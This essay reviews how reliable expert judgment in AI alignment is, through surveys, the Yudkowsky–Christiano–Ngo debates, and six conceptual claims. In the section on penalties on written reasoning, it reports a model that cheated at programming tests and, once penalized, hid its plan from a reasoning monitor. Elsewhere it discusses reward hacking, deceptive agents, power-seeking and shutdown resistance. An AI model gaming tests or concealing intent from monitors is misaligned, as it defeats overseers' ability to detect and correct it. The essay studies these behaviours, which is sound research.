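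A reader pointed out that about five of the fourteen panelists seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, and that at least two more were especially concerned with suffering. Hardly anyone would say that half of the core alignment researchers fit that description. CaML agreed the criticism was fair. The panelists' answers to this statement were also the most spread out in the survey.

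Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed a wider group. Of 1,090 people whom Field emailed, mostly authors of machine learning papers, about a tenth replied, for a total of 111. Their answers formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, thought the risks overstated and believed that people could always switch a misbehaving system off. Others saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives of its own. These clusters aren't camps within alignment, because only 9.3 percent of the respondents were safety researchers, so ten people at most. Average agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), differed a good deal by occupation:

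| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The groups barely differ on self-preservation (last row), but they differ greatly on whether people could switch an AI system off. This is odd, because self-preservation is one of the main reasons for thinking that people might be unable to switch one off. The groups may disagree less about self-preservation than about what follows from it.

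Field suggests that much of the skepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Sixty-three percent of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like self-preservation. People who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, and the causation could run the other way, since people who find the arguments convincing read more of them. Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts to read, and their opinions hardly changed.

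People who find the arguments convincing are the ones who take jobs in the field, and this can make agreement among them worthless as evidence. Suppose that 30 percent of careful readers accept the case that advanced AI is dangerous if the case is sound, and 10 percent if it is unsound, and that only those who accept it become alignment researchers. A randomly chosen reader's acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of the case being sound. But a poll of alignment researchers will find complete agreement whether the case is sound or not, because the poll excludes everyone who rejected the case, so the likelihood ratio for their consensus is 1.

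Selection biases agreement among researchers most on the claims that bring people into the field. It should matter less for a question such as how to define corrigibility, since few people form a view on that before they join.

### What researchers think their colleagues believe

The company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers to test how well asking a few researchers what the field thinks can substitute for a good poll. It found nearly all of them through a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's discussion takes place. Most were under 30, and only about 40 percent had been involved for two years or more. Each person rated a series of statements twice, first for themselves and then as they expected the community to rate them (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*).

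The respondents predicted very accurately which kinds of research their colleagues found promising. Evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ranked highest, and theoretical work, including work on corrigibility, ranked lowest. The respondents misjudged their colleagues' views on two other topics. Most did not expect AGI within five years but believed that the community did. Most also rejected the claim that advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals, but predicted that their colleagues would accept it.

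The answers about AGI are now out of date, but the second mistake matters for predicted verdicts. The researchers misjudged which way their own community leaned on how capabilities research relates to alignment research, which is partly a conceptual question. An AI system that learned alignment researchers' views from what they write about one another could easily make the same mistake.

### The few polls on conceptual claims

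Experts can agree closely about what to do without agreeing on concepts. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) reports a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, out of 92 approached. They rated 50 statements about what companies building AGI should do, and on average they agreed with every one. Some statements had 98 percent agreement. But a researcher who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless and one who expects it to go well can both want companies to take precautions, so a developer can learn little from this agreement about who is right on the underlying questions.

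The closest thing to a poll on conceptual claims is much smaller. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, published *AGI Ruin*, a list of some forty reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team then rated the items from "agree" to "disagree" and published the results as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. One item was the claim that corrigibility is "anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning", meaning roughly that a system good at choosing actions for their results will tend not to accept correction.

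Yudkowsky's claim was one of the items with the most agreement. A developer relying on an AI system that had correctly forecast the vote would have concluded that the experts endorsed the claim, but some of their comments expressed reservations. One expert called it misleading. Another thought that researchers could avoid building arbitrarily consequentialist systems. A third accepted the sentence but rejected the apparent view behind it, that everything tends toward pure consequentialism. The team was working on corrigible systems at the time and thought the difficulties might be surmountable.

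On many items, people similarly agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how much it added to the risk, and the team concluded that it should have scored the two separately. Also, some members had rated the original arguments, while others had rated one- or two-sentence summaries. But the team really was divided on several items, such as whether fairly weak AI systems could get the world through the dangerous period. The person who ran the survey hoped other groups would repeat it, but a year later none seemed to have done so.

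A few questions in CaML's polls are conceptual, and their wording causes similar problems. In the forum vote, 89 percent thought that if alignment continues to promote particular characteristics, compassion should be among them. One dissenter objected that compassion is ill defined and can be interpreted in more or less paternalistic ways, so the majority may have agreed only on the word. The forum's votes were most spread out on the claim that the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering, but there the two sides may not have disagreed. Many who accepted the claim seem to have meant that the topic gets little attention given the moral stakes, and many who rejected it seem to have meant that it gets a lot compared with what most people think it deserves, so both could be right.

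No survey of this kind seems to have asked alignment researchers which definition of corrigibility to adopt. A developer trying to predict their answer to such a question has essentially no poll to check the prediction against, and would have to run one.

### Two camps in their own words

The written debates show why the votes are hard to interpret. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* divides much of the field into two loose camps. "Prosers", who include Paul Christiano and most safety researchers in industry, expect AI to improve gradually, value experiments on existing systems, and tend to be more optimistic. "Poets", who are common at MIRI, expect sudden jumps, put more weight on theory, and tend to be pessimistic.

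The labels are only a rough guide to individual researchers' views. The reviewer, a self-described Poet, disagrees with both Christiano and Yudkowsky and thinks that teaching AI systems human values is more promising than making them corrigible. Yudkowsky objected to being called a Poet because he thought that neither theory nor small safe experiments would be enough, and that humanity should stop and first make people more intelligent. Predicting his opinion on this from the camp's description would have given the wrong answer. The reviewer amended the text after his objection.

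In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, held the first of a series of discussions that MIRI published. Ngo suggested that AI systems might come to understand the world far better than people do while being much less agentic, or inclined to pursue goals. He thought such systems could help solve alignment before dangerous ones existed. Yudkowsky replied that understanding the world and pursuing goals in it have too much in common to separate, just as a system trained to drive red cars well would also be able to drive blue ones. Ngo pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do some reasoning without being very agentic. Yudkowsky thought it worked by memorizing huge numbers of shallow patterns.

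Yudkowsky and Ngo did narrow their disagreement. Yudkowsky allowed that a shallow system might prove a theorem only slightly beyond human reach, but denied that helping with alignment was a comparable task. Ngo kept returning to intermediate systems, which are somewhat above human level but still don't have the goal of taking over.

Their later exchanges were about whether Yudkowsky's concept of consequentialism was clear enough to use. As quoted in Shah and Yudkowsky (2022), *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, Ngo wanted either a full explanation of the concept or impressive predictions people had made with it in advance, because otherwise he couldn't tell a precise idea from a suggestive metaphor. Yudkowsky considered this the wrong test. He thought people could fairly demand predictions from an empirical theory such as Newton's gravity, but that probability theory is a tool for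 organizing what one knows, so people should ask how one knows it fits the case at hand. By this point they disagreed about both the concept and what could count as evidence for it, and a poll on whether "advanced AI will be consequentialist" would have missed most of this disagreement.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, then drafted a summary of the debate for a newsletter and sent it to Ngo and Yudkowsky to check. Yudkowsky objected to the phrase "main argument", and to a sentence about constraining an AI system's goals because he didn't divide up the problem that way. The draft also called Ngo's proposal plausible but unlikely, and Yudkowsky replied that it was not plausible at all. Shah had taken "plausible" from a sentence in the debate that ranked the proposal among the more plausible miracles. Even a careful colleague with the whole transcript can misstate an expert's position,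 so forecasts of that position need to be checked with the expert. Shah strongly agreed that consequentialist reasoning was a major danger but remained more optimistic than Yudkowsky, and gave three reasons.

News did change opinions a little when the question was closer to an ordinary forecast. Christiano and Yudkowsky, for example, disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance. In October 2021 Yudkowsky called one result an "iota of evidence" for Christiano's side. Two weeks later he thought another result, if the reports were true, flatly contradicted Christiano's view.

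*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano's 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect AI catastrophe, contains nineteen points of agreement and more than twenty of disagreement. Christiano agrees that powerful AI systems have a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and that researchers will have to rely on careful reasoning, without much feedback, for some of the highest-level questions. One central disagreement is conceptual. Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but accuses Yudkowsky of confusing this with the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments, which Christiano rejects. They also disagree about what to conclude from MIRI's failure to find a coherent formula for corrigibility. Christiano thinks it is little evidence that corrigibility is unworkable, because so few people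 had tried.

Christiano withdrew one phrase, about how soon AI systems would make human contributions to alignment obsolete, after a reader objected to it, but that reader agreed with almost everything else on the list. Another reader judged that most people working on alignment were closer to Christiano than to Yudkowsky. That may well be true, but it is one reader's impression, and impressions of the field can be far wrong, as AE Studio's respondents show.

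In December 2022, Christiano and Gabriel Alfour also debated whether experiments can teach researchers enough. Alfour, of the AI safety company Conjecture, argued that people are bad at breaking up abstract concepts such as "corrigibility", building feedback loops for abstract work, and reaching agreement on it. Christiano answered that researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking (getting a high score by means the designers didn't intend) in the laboratory, and had a better than even chance of studying deceptive alignment there too, if it turned out to be a problem.

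Christiano also forecast that companies would spend 5 to 50 percent of their total investment on alignment, while Alfour forecast 1 to 5 percent. Christiano suspected that Alfour wouldn't count much of the spending as real alignment work, and Alfour agreed. Their forecasts therefore differed at least partly because they had different concepts of alignment work. By the end they had identified a narrower disagreement about what happens when a well-behaved AI system becomes part of a larger system that nobody has aligned. They agreed in principle that a model with even a simple notepad can do kinds of thinking that don't happen inside the model alone, but neither adopted the other's overall view.

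People still disagreed in February 2026 about Ngo's 2021 proposal to have AI systems do alignment research. In memos for the Summit, some attendees treated it as a workable strategy. Others asked whether it was a plan or only a prediction, and how it differed from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best. Attendees also disagreed about how well alignment was going. Some thought developers had largely dealt with the worrying signs in current models, while others thought those models were meaningfully misaligned. These disagreements remained even though attendees could examine far more capable systems than Ngo and Yudkowsky could in 2021.

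### Eight weeks of trying to agree

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people disagreed about AI risk because they misunderstood one another or hadn't debated for long enough. The study followed up on large disagreements in the institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven skeptics. The concerned participants were domain experts recommended by staff at the project's funder and members of the effective altruism community. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, and only two were domain experts. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

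The median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 percent at the start to 20 percent at the end in the concerned group, and rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent among the skeptics. The discussion contributed little to this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

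Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. Both groups also put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at close to 90 percent. They then looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds about the longer term. One of the best was whether evaluators would find dangerous capabilities in AI systems, such as the ability to copy themselves and avoid shutdown. On average, the answer was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups.

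The groups were much closer over a longer period. The skeptics gave a median probability of 30 percent to a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI in the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 percent. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this by 2450.

The remaining differences seemed to come from general views of the world. The skeptics began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group began with what happened to other species after more intelligent ones arrived, such as the large mammals that died out when humans reached their continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. How far to trust such arguments is itself a conceptual question that affects most others in alignment, so an expert's answer to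 it may strongly influence their verdicts on many safety arguments.

The project is limited evidence about alignment researchers because the institute chose people who disagreed, and most of the skeptics didn't work on AI. Still, it found that learning whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030 would be highly informative to both groups. The institute thinks people would mostly take such a change as a sign that surprising new facts had emerged, but deference to peers would produce the same pattern.

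### What a split vote proves

Disagreement limits how accurate experts can be on average, and calculating the limit doesn't require knowing the right answer. Suppose 100 experts split 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question. Either 60 of them are right or 40 are, so their average accuracy on that question is at most 60 percent. Over many yes-or-no questions, their average accuracy can't exceed the average share of experts in the majority.

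The Summit's respondents put the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 at 34 percent on average, which leaves 66 percent for no catastrophe. Whichever happens, they will have given it an average probability of at most 66 percent. This doesn't necessarily make them poor forecasters, because a good forecaster would also hedge on an uncertain event.

The limit assumes that everyone answered the same question, which is doubtful when the question uses a word like "neglected" or "corrigible". It also applies to the average expert, and one camp can be much more accurate than the average. If the 60 and the 40 are fixed camps that take opposite sides on every question, their accuracies must add up to 100 percent. One camp, possibly the smaller one, might be right about everything. So the split shows only that the two camps can't both be reliable. A developer with no reason to favor either should expect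 each to be right half the time, but could learn more from how their past claims turned out.

A majority can be reliable even when a field splits 60 to 40. In Condorcet's theorem, a large group of independent people who are each right 60 percent of the time will split about 60 to 40 on every question, and the majority will nearly always be right. A record of who dissents on each question can distinguish this case from a field with two fixed camps. The dissenters would change from question to question if people judged independently, but would stay the same if the camps were fixed. With fixed camps, the majority's verdict would be the opinion of the larger camp, however many members it had.

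The debates suggest that alignment is closer to the second case, at least on how hard the problem is, but they involve only a few prominent people. DeepMind's ratings can't settle this because the team sorted the answers to each item from agreement to disagreement, which hides who gave each answer. AE Studio released its anonymized raw data, so anyone can check whether the same respondents dissent on multiple questions, but few of its questions were conceptual.

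## What became of six conceptual claims in alignment

Surveys and debates show what alignment researchers believe, but not how often they are right. Some evidence of their accuracy comes from older conceptual claims that researchers have since tested, corrected or given up. Later work can refute or confirm a claim, its supporters can narrow it or abandon it as impractical, or it can remain disputed. It also matters who believed the claim, because one author's mistake is weak evidence about what a large majority of experts would get wrong.

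### Optimal agents and power

Many alignment researchers accept instrumental convergence, and so expect capable AI agents to resist shutdown and gather resources whatever their goals. They used to support this mostly with informal arguments, but Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a version of it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019).

Their setting is a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states, collects a reward in each, and discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns more. The power of a state s is roughly what an optimal agent could earn from there, averaged over many possible reward functions R:

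POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V* is the most that the agent can earn starting from s. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down has power 1/2, because it collects one random reward forever. An agent that can settle in either of two states has power 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two random rewards.

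The main proofs work by swapping rewards between states. Suppose an agent that cares about the long run can settle in any of three states, one of which is shutdown, and the rewards are 3, 2 and 1. Two of the six ways to assign those rewards give shutdown the highest, so the agent avoids shutdown under the other four. With a thousand other states to settle in, it would avoid shutdown under all but about one assignment in a thousand. More generally, if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, at least as many permutations of any reward function favor the first action as favor the second.

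Turner and colleagues' results cover only optimal policies in finite environments. They noted that learned policies are rarely optimal and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal policies would take resources at other agents' expense.

Turner and colleagues published the paper in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Others extended the model. Some alignment researchers gave the paper to machine learning colleagues as a more respectable source than the essays and books where the idea had mostly appeared. Nobody seems to have polled the field on what the theorems showed about real systems.

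Turner later rejected this use of the theorems. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner 2024), Turner reports having "misdirected thousands of hours" to proving them in the mistaken belief that reinforcement learning produces systems that try to maximize reward. Turner argues that in current methods, reward controls how strongly each training example changes the network, and the trained network need not have reward as a goal. A footnote describes both of Turner's power-seeking papers as "irrelevant counting arguments".

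The essay borrows a parallel from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope to explain what is wrong with counting. Almost all functions that fit a set of training examples give wrong answers on new examples. Counting functions would therefore lead us to expect that neural networks can't generalize, yet a network that has seen only some four-digit additions learns to do the rest. Belrose and Pope were criticizing the argument that training will probably produce scheming models because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, but their objection applies equally to counting reward functions.

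Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the theorems but argues that an agent that wants to keep its options open needn't want to disempower humanity, just as someone who finds money useful needn't be willing to rob a bank. Thorstad also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most permutations favor going there. If defenders of the argument accept this, developers could remove the danger by adding a Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see Dreamland as little different from being shut down, then the number of states, which the original argument relied on, is a poor guide to what agents want. The second reply seems intuitively right to most people, and it's hard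 to see how the original argument could still work if it is.

Some researchers think Turner overstated his claim. They point out that programs like DeepMind's AlphaZero do search for high reward, and that future systems may do so too. Turner agreed with one reader that very long training on rich tasks, with rewards for outcomes, "could be a very bad idea".

This claim was narrowed. The theorems are still true, but they support much less about real AI systems than some readers thought. Whether capable agents will seek power is still disputed.

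### Debate and flaws that nobody can find

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, so that people could train systems more capable than themselves. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They said that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

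Their theoretical support came from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources it takes to solve them. A judge limited to fast computations can decide problems in the class NP by checking a solution that one debater supplies. If a second debater can respond, the judge can also settle questions of the form "is there an x that works against every y?" With more rounds, the judge can decide any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns.

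For example, a judge can settle how many primes there are below a billion by testing one number. Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. They then split that half the same way, and after about thirty rounds Alice's claim covers a single number, which the judge tests for primality.

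Bob can always find the false half because the proof gives both debaters unlimited computing power. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported that in debates between people about physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They illustrated this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody has found. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but an honest opponent who could reliably tell which one would also be able to factor the number.

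Barnes and Christiano doubted that this particular trick would work on a judge, but they could construct arguments with the same defect for all the physics questions they had been studying. Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If an argument has 100 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 10 will miss the error nine times in ten. They had hoped that debate could verify anything that has a human-understandable argument, however long, but now called this hope "overly optimistic".

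It isn't clear how many researchers shared the hope. People at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute worked on debate, but a researcher can spend years on an idea without thinking it will probably succeed. Irving and others had also raised the general problem some years before 2020, and Christiano helped write both the original proposal and the criticism.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a later protocol that deals with part of the problem. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob gives each one a probability. To win, Alice must show that one of his probabilities is too high or too low. If she has hidden a flaw so well that neither of them can find it, Bob can give low probabilities to many of her claims, and she can't show that any of them is unreasonable. But correct arguments also lose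 if their conclusions depend on very small changes in the probabilities. Some people who had worked on the original problem thought this left their examples unsolved.

The main theorem in an earlier preprint of that paper contained an error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had defined stability, the condition that excludes such delicate arguments, with conditional probabilities where they needed marginal ones. Three of them found and fixed the mistake. An expert verdict may therefore be wrong for a while even when a question can be settled by proof.

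Experiments on debate have given mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known technical subjects, had them read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and asked again. The study was designed so that about half of these judges started with a false belief. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after the debate, but didn't improve when a single AI system argued for one answer. When AI models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, a change that may be due to chance.

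Elasky and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found clearer evidence of when debate works, using code and logic tasks that a program can check. Debate helped in three of five model pairings. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. A single critique gave most of the benefit. Kenton and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found less reward hacking when they trained a model with debate than with ordinary AI feedback.

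None of this removes the worry about hidden flaws. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, which left little room for a long obfuscated argument, and the judges were still wrong more than 40 percent of the time. Researchers gave up the hope that debate could verify arguments of any length because it required debaters with unlimited computing power. The narrower claim that debate can help a weaker judge under certain conditions has some support.

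### Coherence and expected utility

For years, many writers on alignment argued that a capable agent must act as if it maximizes expected utility, giving each outcome a number and picking the action with the highest average. Otherwise, they said, it would follow a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off than another it could have chosen. The usual example is an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone can charge it a cent for each swap until it has its original item back and is three cents poorer. Yudkowsky and others cited "coherence theorems" as the general proof.

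Elliott Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem proves that agents will follow dominated strategies unless they can be represented as maximizing expected utility. The most famous candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that if an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms, a utility function represents them. It doesn't prove that an agent that violates an axiom will follow a dominated strategy.

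Thornley focused on the axiom of completeness, which requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. (It can't be indifferent, because an agent indifferent between A and B would prefer A+ to B.) This agent might swap A+ for B and then B for A, ending up with less than it had. It can prevent this by never choosing an option that is worse than one it turned down earlier. After swapping A+ for B, it would refuse to swap B for A. It then avoids dominated strategies even though no utility function represents its preferences.

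In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell replied that an agent of this kind resembles a committee whose members can each veto a trade. The members could often all expect to gain by agreeing in advance to give up some vetoes, which would make the committee behave more like an expected utility maximizer. This may be right, but it is an argument about what agents would tend to become, while the original claim was about what theorems prove. Thornley wasn't persuaded, and has proposed using incomplete preferences to build agents that allow people to shut them down.

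People often repeated the claim, but there was no consensus on what it implied. Rohin Shah had argued in 2018 that any behavior fits some utility function, so the theorems alone predict little about what an agent will do.

Whether capable agents will tend to maximize expected utility is still disputed, but the claim that existing theorems prove they will has been refuted. The refuted claim wasn't a conceptual question, because anyone could have checked it against the theorems. It probably lasted as long as it did because people relied on one another's summaries, like the followers in Goldman's example who add no evidence to their guru's opinion.

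### What people had predicted about human values

In older writing about AI risk, machines often do harm by following instructions too literally. Thorstad quotes an example from Stuart Russell in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumors so it can test more drugs. One lesson writers drew was that human values are too complicated to write down in full.

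Language models turned out to handle such examples well. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. In October 2023 Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster (not the philosopher Zach Barnett), argued that these abilities count against the older arguments. In his view, GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people, so developers had something close to a usable specification of human values. On his reading, MIRI researchers had expected this to be very hard to get.

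Yudkowsky replied that this misread what MIRI had written. He said the difficulty had always been getting human values into an AI system's preferences, and that their appearing in its picture of the world was no surprise. The two sides agreed about what GPT-4 could do but disagreed about what people had predicted years earlier.

Rob Bensinger published an essay in 2013 called *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, so at least some people in those discussions clearly expected advanced AI to understand human values. But Matthew Barnett's charge was that MIRI had expected a usable specification of those values to be hard to get, not that it had expected AI to misunderstand them. The essay's title doesn't address that charge.

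One defender of the older arguments answered it more directly. The defender said that specifying values had never seemed so hard if a developer could point to a careful human's judgment instead of writing the values out. Pointing to a language model's imitation of a human would be much worse, because small errors in its ethical reasoning could grow into large ones. As a test, the defender proposed training one of the next models only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines ought to do, and predicted that it wouldn't come up with indirect methods such as pointing to a human's judgment.

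This case is still disputed. Better models alone can't resolve it, because a model's good answers show its knowledge, and the main disagreement now is whether that knowledge will guide its behavior. An experiment also wouldn't reveal what writers meant ten years earlier. Those writers could have prevented much of the argument by stating which results would prove them wrong.

### Predictors and agents

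Language models are first trained only to predict text, a stage called pre-training. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues argued that a model trained this way is more likely to end up pursuing its training objective than a model trained on a different one, because prediction is a simple objective. They hoped to use such a predictor to obtain alignment research.

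The predictor they had in mind chooses each output because it is the best prediction. It doesn't act on the world to make later predictions easier, for example by turning the planet into a supercomputer. They listed other things a language model might turn out to be, including a loose collection of heuristics and a deceptive agent trying to gain power.

One team made this claim, and it was controversial. Yudkowsky, Christiano and others had published arguments that a sufficiently advanced system trained to imitate people could become dangerous, and Hubinger had co-written one of them in 2019.

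In early 2024, Hubinger put the chance that scaling up pre-training alone would cause catastrophic misalignment at 5 to 10 percent. In late 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger 2025) lowered the estimate to 1 to 5 percent, because much larger models had continued to look like predictors. Going by the midpoints, the odds fell by a factor of about 2.6, so Hubinger treated nearly two years of observations as modest evidence against the risk.

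Seeing a model that looks like a predictor seems to be only modest evidence that it is one, because a deceptive agent would try to look the same. Hubinger is also not the ideal judge of whether his own claim came true, although he wasn't using it to argue that everything is fine. He considered long training on real-world tasks, with rewards for outcomes, much more dangerous than pre-training, and in early 2024 gave it a 20 to 25 percent chance of being catastrophic. Developers are moving toward that kind of training, so the claim about pre-training covers less and less of how they make their models.

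According to its author, the claim has been confirmed for models up to late 2025. The argument was supposed to hold however large models become, but nobody has confirmed that. Hubinger also thinks the pattern might not continue.

### Penalties on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to look for signs of cheating. Developers may also want to penalize a model whenever it writes that it intends to cheat. In his 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe, Yudkowsky warned more generally that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

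In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested the idea on a model that had learned to cheat at programming tasks, for instance by making tests pass without solving the problem. At first the model often stated its plan openly. When the researchers penalized it for doing so, it stopped mentioning the plan but still cheated much of the time. A few months later, about forty researchers from several companies and institutes published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which warned that such training could make written reasoning useless for monitoring. The paper is good evidence that the claim was widely accepted, but not that researchers foresaw the problem, since OpenAI had already published its results.

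A penalty can also remove some cheating and hide some of the rest. In a hypothetical example, a model cheats 100 times and mentions it 90 times before a penalty, then cheats 60 times and mentions it 30 times after.

The penalty has then removed 40 percent of the cheating, but the number of cases a monitor can't detect has tripled, from 10 to 30. Such a result is consistent with Yudkowsky's warning, which mentioned both effects, but not with the slogan that penalties only hide bad behavior.

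OpenAI's experiment confirmed that such penalties can hide bad behavior, although it covered only programming tasks. Whether the penalties also remove a useful amount of bad behavior probably depends on the model and the strength of the penalty.

### Why the cases give no error rate

Whether a claim counts as a failure depends heavily on how broadly it is worded, so dividing the failures by six would not give a reliable error rate for the field.

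| Subject | Broad wording | Outcome | Narrow wording | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Capable agents will seek power over people | Still disputed | Most permutations of rewards favor keeping options open | Confirmed, by proof |
| Debate | Debate can verify arguments of any length | Abandoned as impractical | Debate sometimes makes a weaker judge more accurate | Confirmed |
| Coherence | Theorems prove that capable agents must maximize expected utility | Refuted | Agents that satisfy four axioms act as if they do | Confirmed, by proof |
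| Human values | Human values are too complicated to specify | Still disputed | It is hard to make AI systems care about them | Still disputed |
| Prediction | Training on prediction never produces an agent | Still disputed | It had not done so by late 2025 | Confirmed, by its author's account |
| Penalties | Penalties hide bad behavior and remove none | Still disputed | Penalties hide some bad behavior | Confirmed |

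A critic could score the broad wordings and find none of the six claims confirmed, while a defender would find five confirmed by scoring the narrow ones. Both could quote people who had said something close to the version they scored.

The choice of cases is just as open to hindsight. A critic could add Nick Bostrom's 2014 judgment that reinforcement learning "looks unpromising" as a way to give AI systems good goals. Turner considers this badly wrong because developers now rely on reinforcement learning to make models behave. Bostrom's defenders reply that the passage was about a different kind of reinforcement learning. Someone defending the experts' record could add other warnings that came true. Nobody has a list of all the conceptual claims that alignment researchers have made, and people mostly remember the ones that led to a dispute or a surprise. If four of the six claims had failed,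 we wouldn't know whether those were four failures among ten claims or among five hundred.

Even a random sample of six would be too small, since if four of the six claims had held up, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 96 percent. These six also aren't independent. The power-seeking theorems model agents as maximizers, and the coherence argument was a main reason for thinking that real agents would be maximizers, so one mistake could easily have undermined both.

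The revisions could mean that alignment researchers are often wrong, or that they are good at finding their mistakes. Christiano helped find the main problem with debate two years after proposing it, and Turner publicly criticized work that had taken thousands of hours. Deciding between the two interpretations would require knowing how many mistakes nobody has found.

A method biologists use to count fish in a lake might also help estimate how many flawed claims reviewers have missed. Suppose two teams separately review the same claims. One finds 10 flawed claims, the other finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The second team found 4 of the first team's 10, which suggests that it finds about 40 percent of all flawed claims. If its 8 are 40 percent of the total, there are about 20 flawed claims, and the teams together have found 14 of them. If the teams share assumptions, they will tend to find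 the same flaws and miss the same ones, and the estimate will be too low.

The cases are more useful for seeing where the reasoning went wrong. The basic theorems about power-seeking, debate and coherence were correct, and the errors came when people applied them to real AI systems or cited them for claims they didn't prove. An expert who endorses "the theorem shows that AI will seek power" may have checked only the theorem. A developer would do better to ask experts separately whether the mathematics is correct and whether its assumptions fit the system.

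A fair scoring exercise would have to begin before anyone knew the answers. Its organizers would choose claims by a fixed rule, such as taking every conceptual claim in a year's papers from certain venues. They would have people from opposing camps agree on the exact wording of each claim and on what would count as true or false, and ask a specified group of experts for probabilities. Graders would later judge the outcomes without knowing who had believed what. The published results would have to include unresolved claims, since those that get resolved may be easier. The sample would also need plenty of false claims, because testing whether experts track the truth requires measuring how often they accept false claims.

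None of the six claims seems to have a complete record of this kind. DeepMind's 2022 ratings of Yudkowsky's list come closest, since they give a named team's dated verdicts on some forty claims. The team was small, and the ratings lack probabilities and agreed tests, but someone could start grading the items that have since become testable.

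## How experts have done where the answer came late

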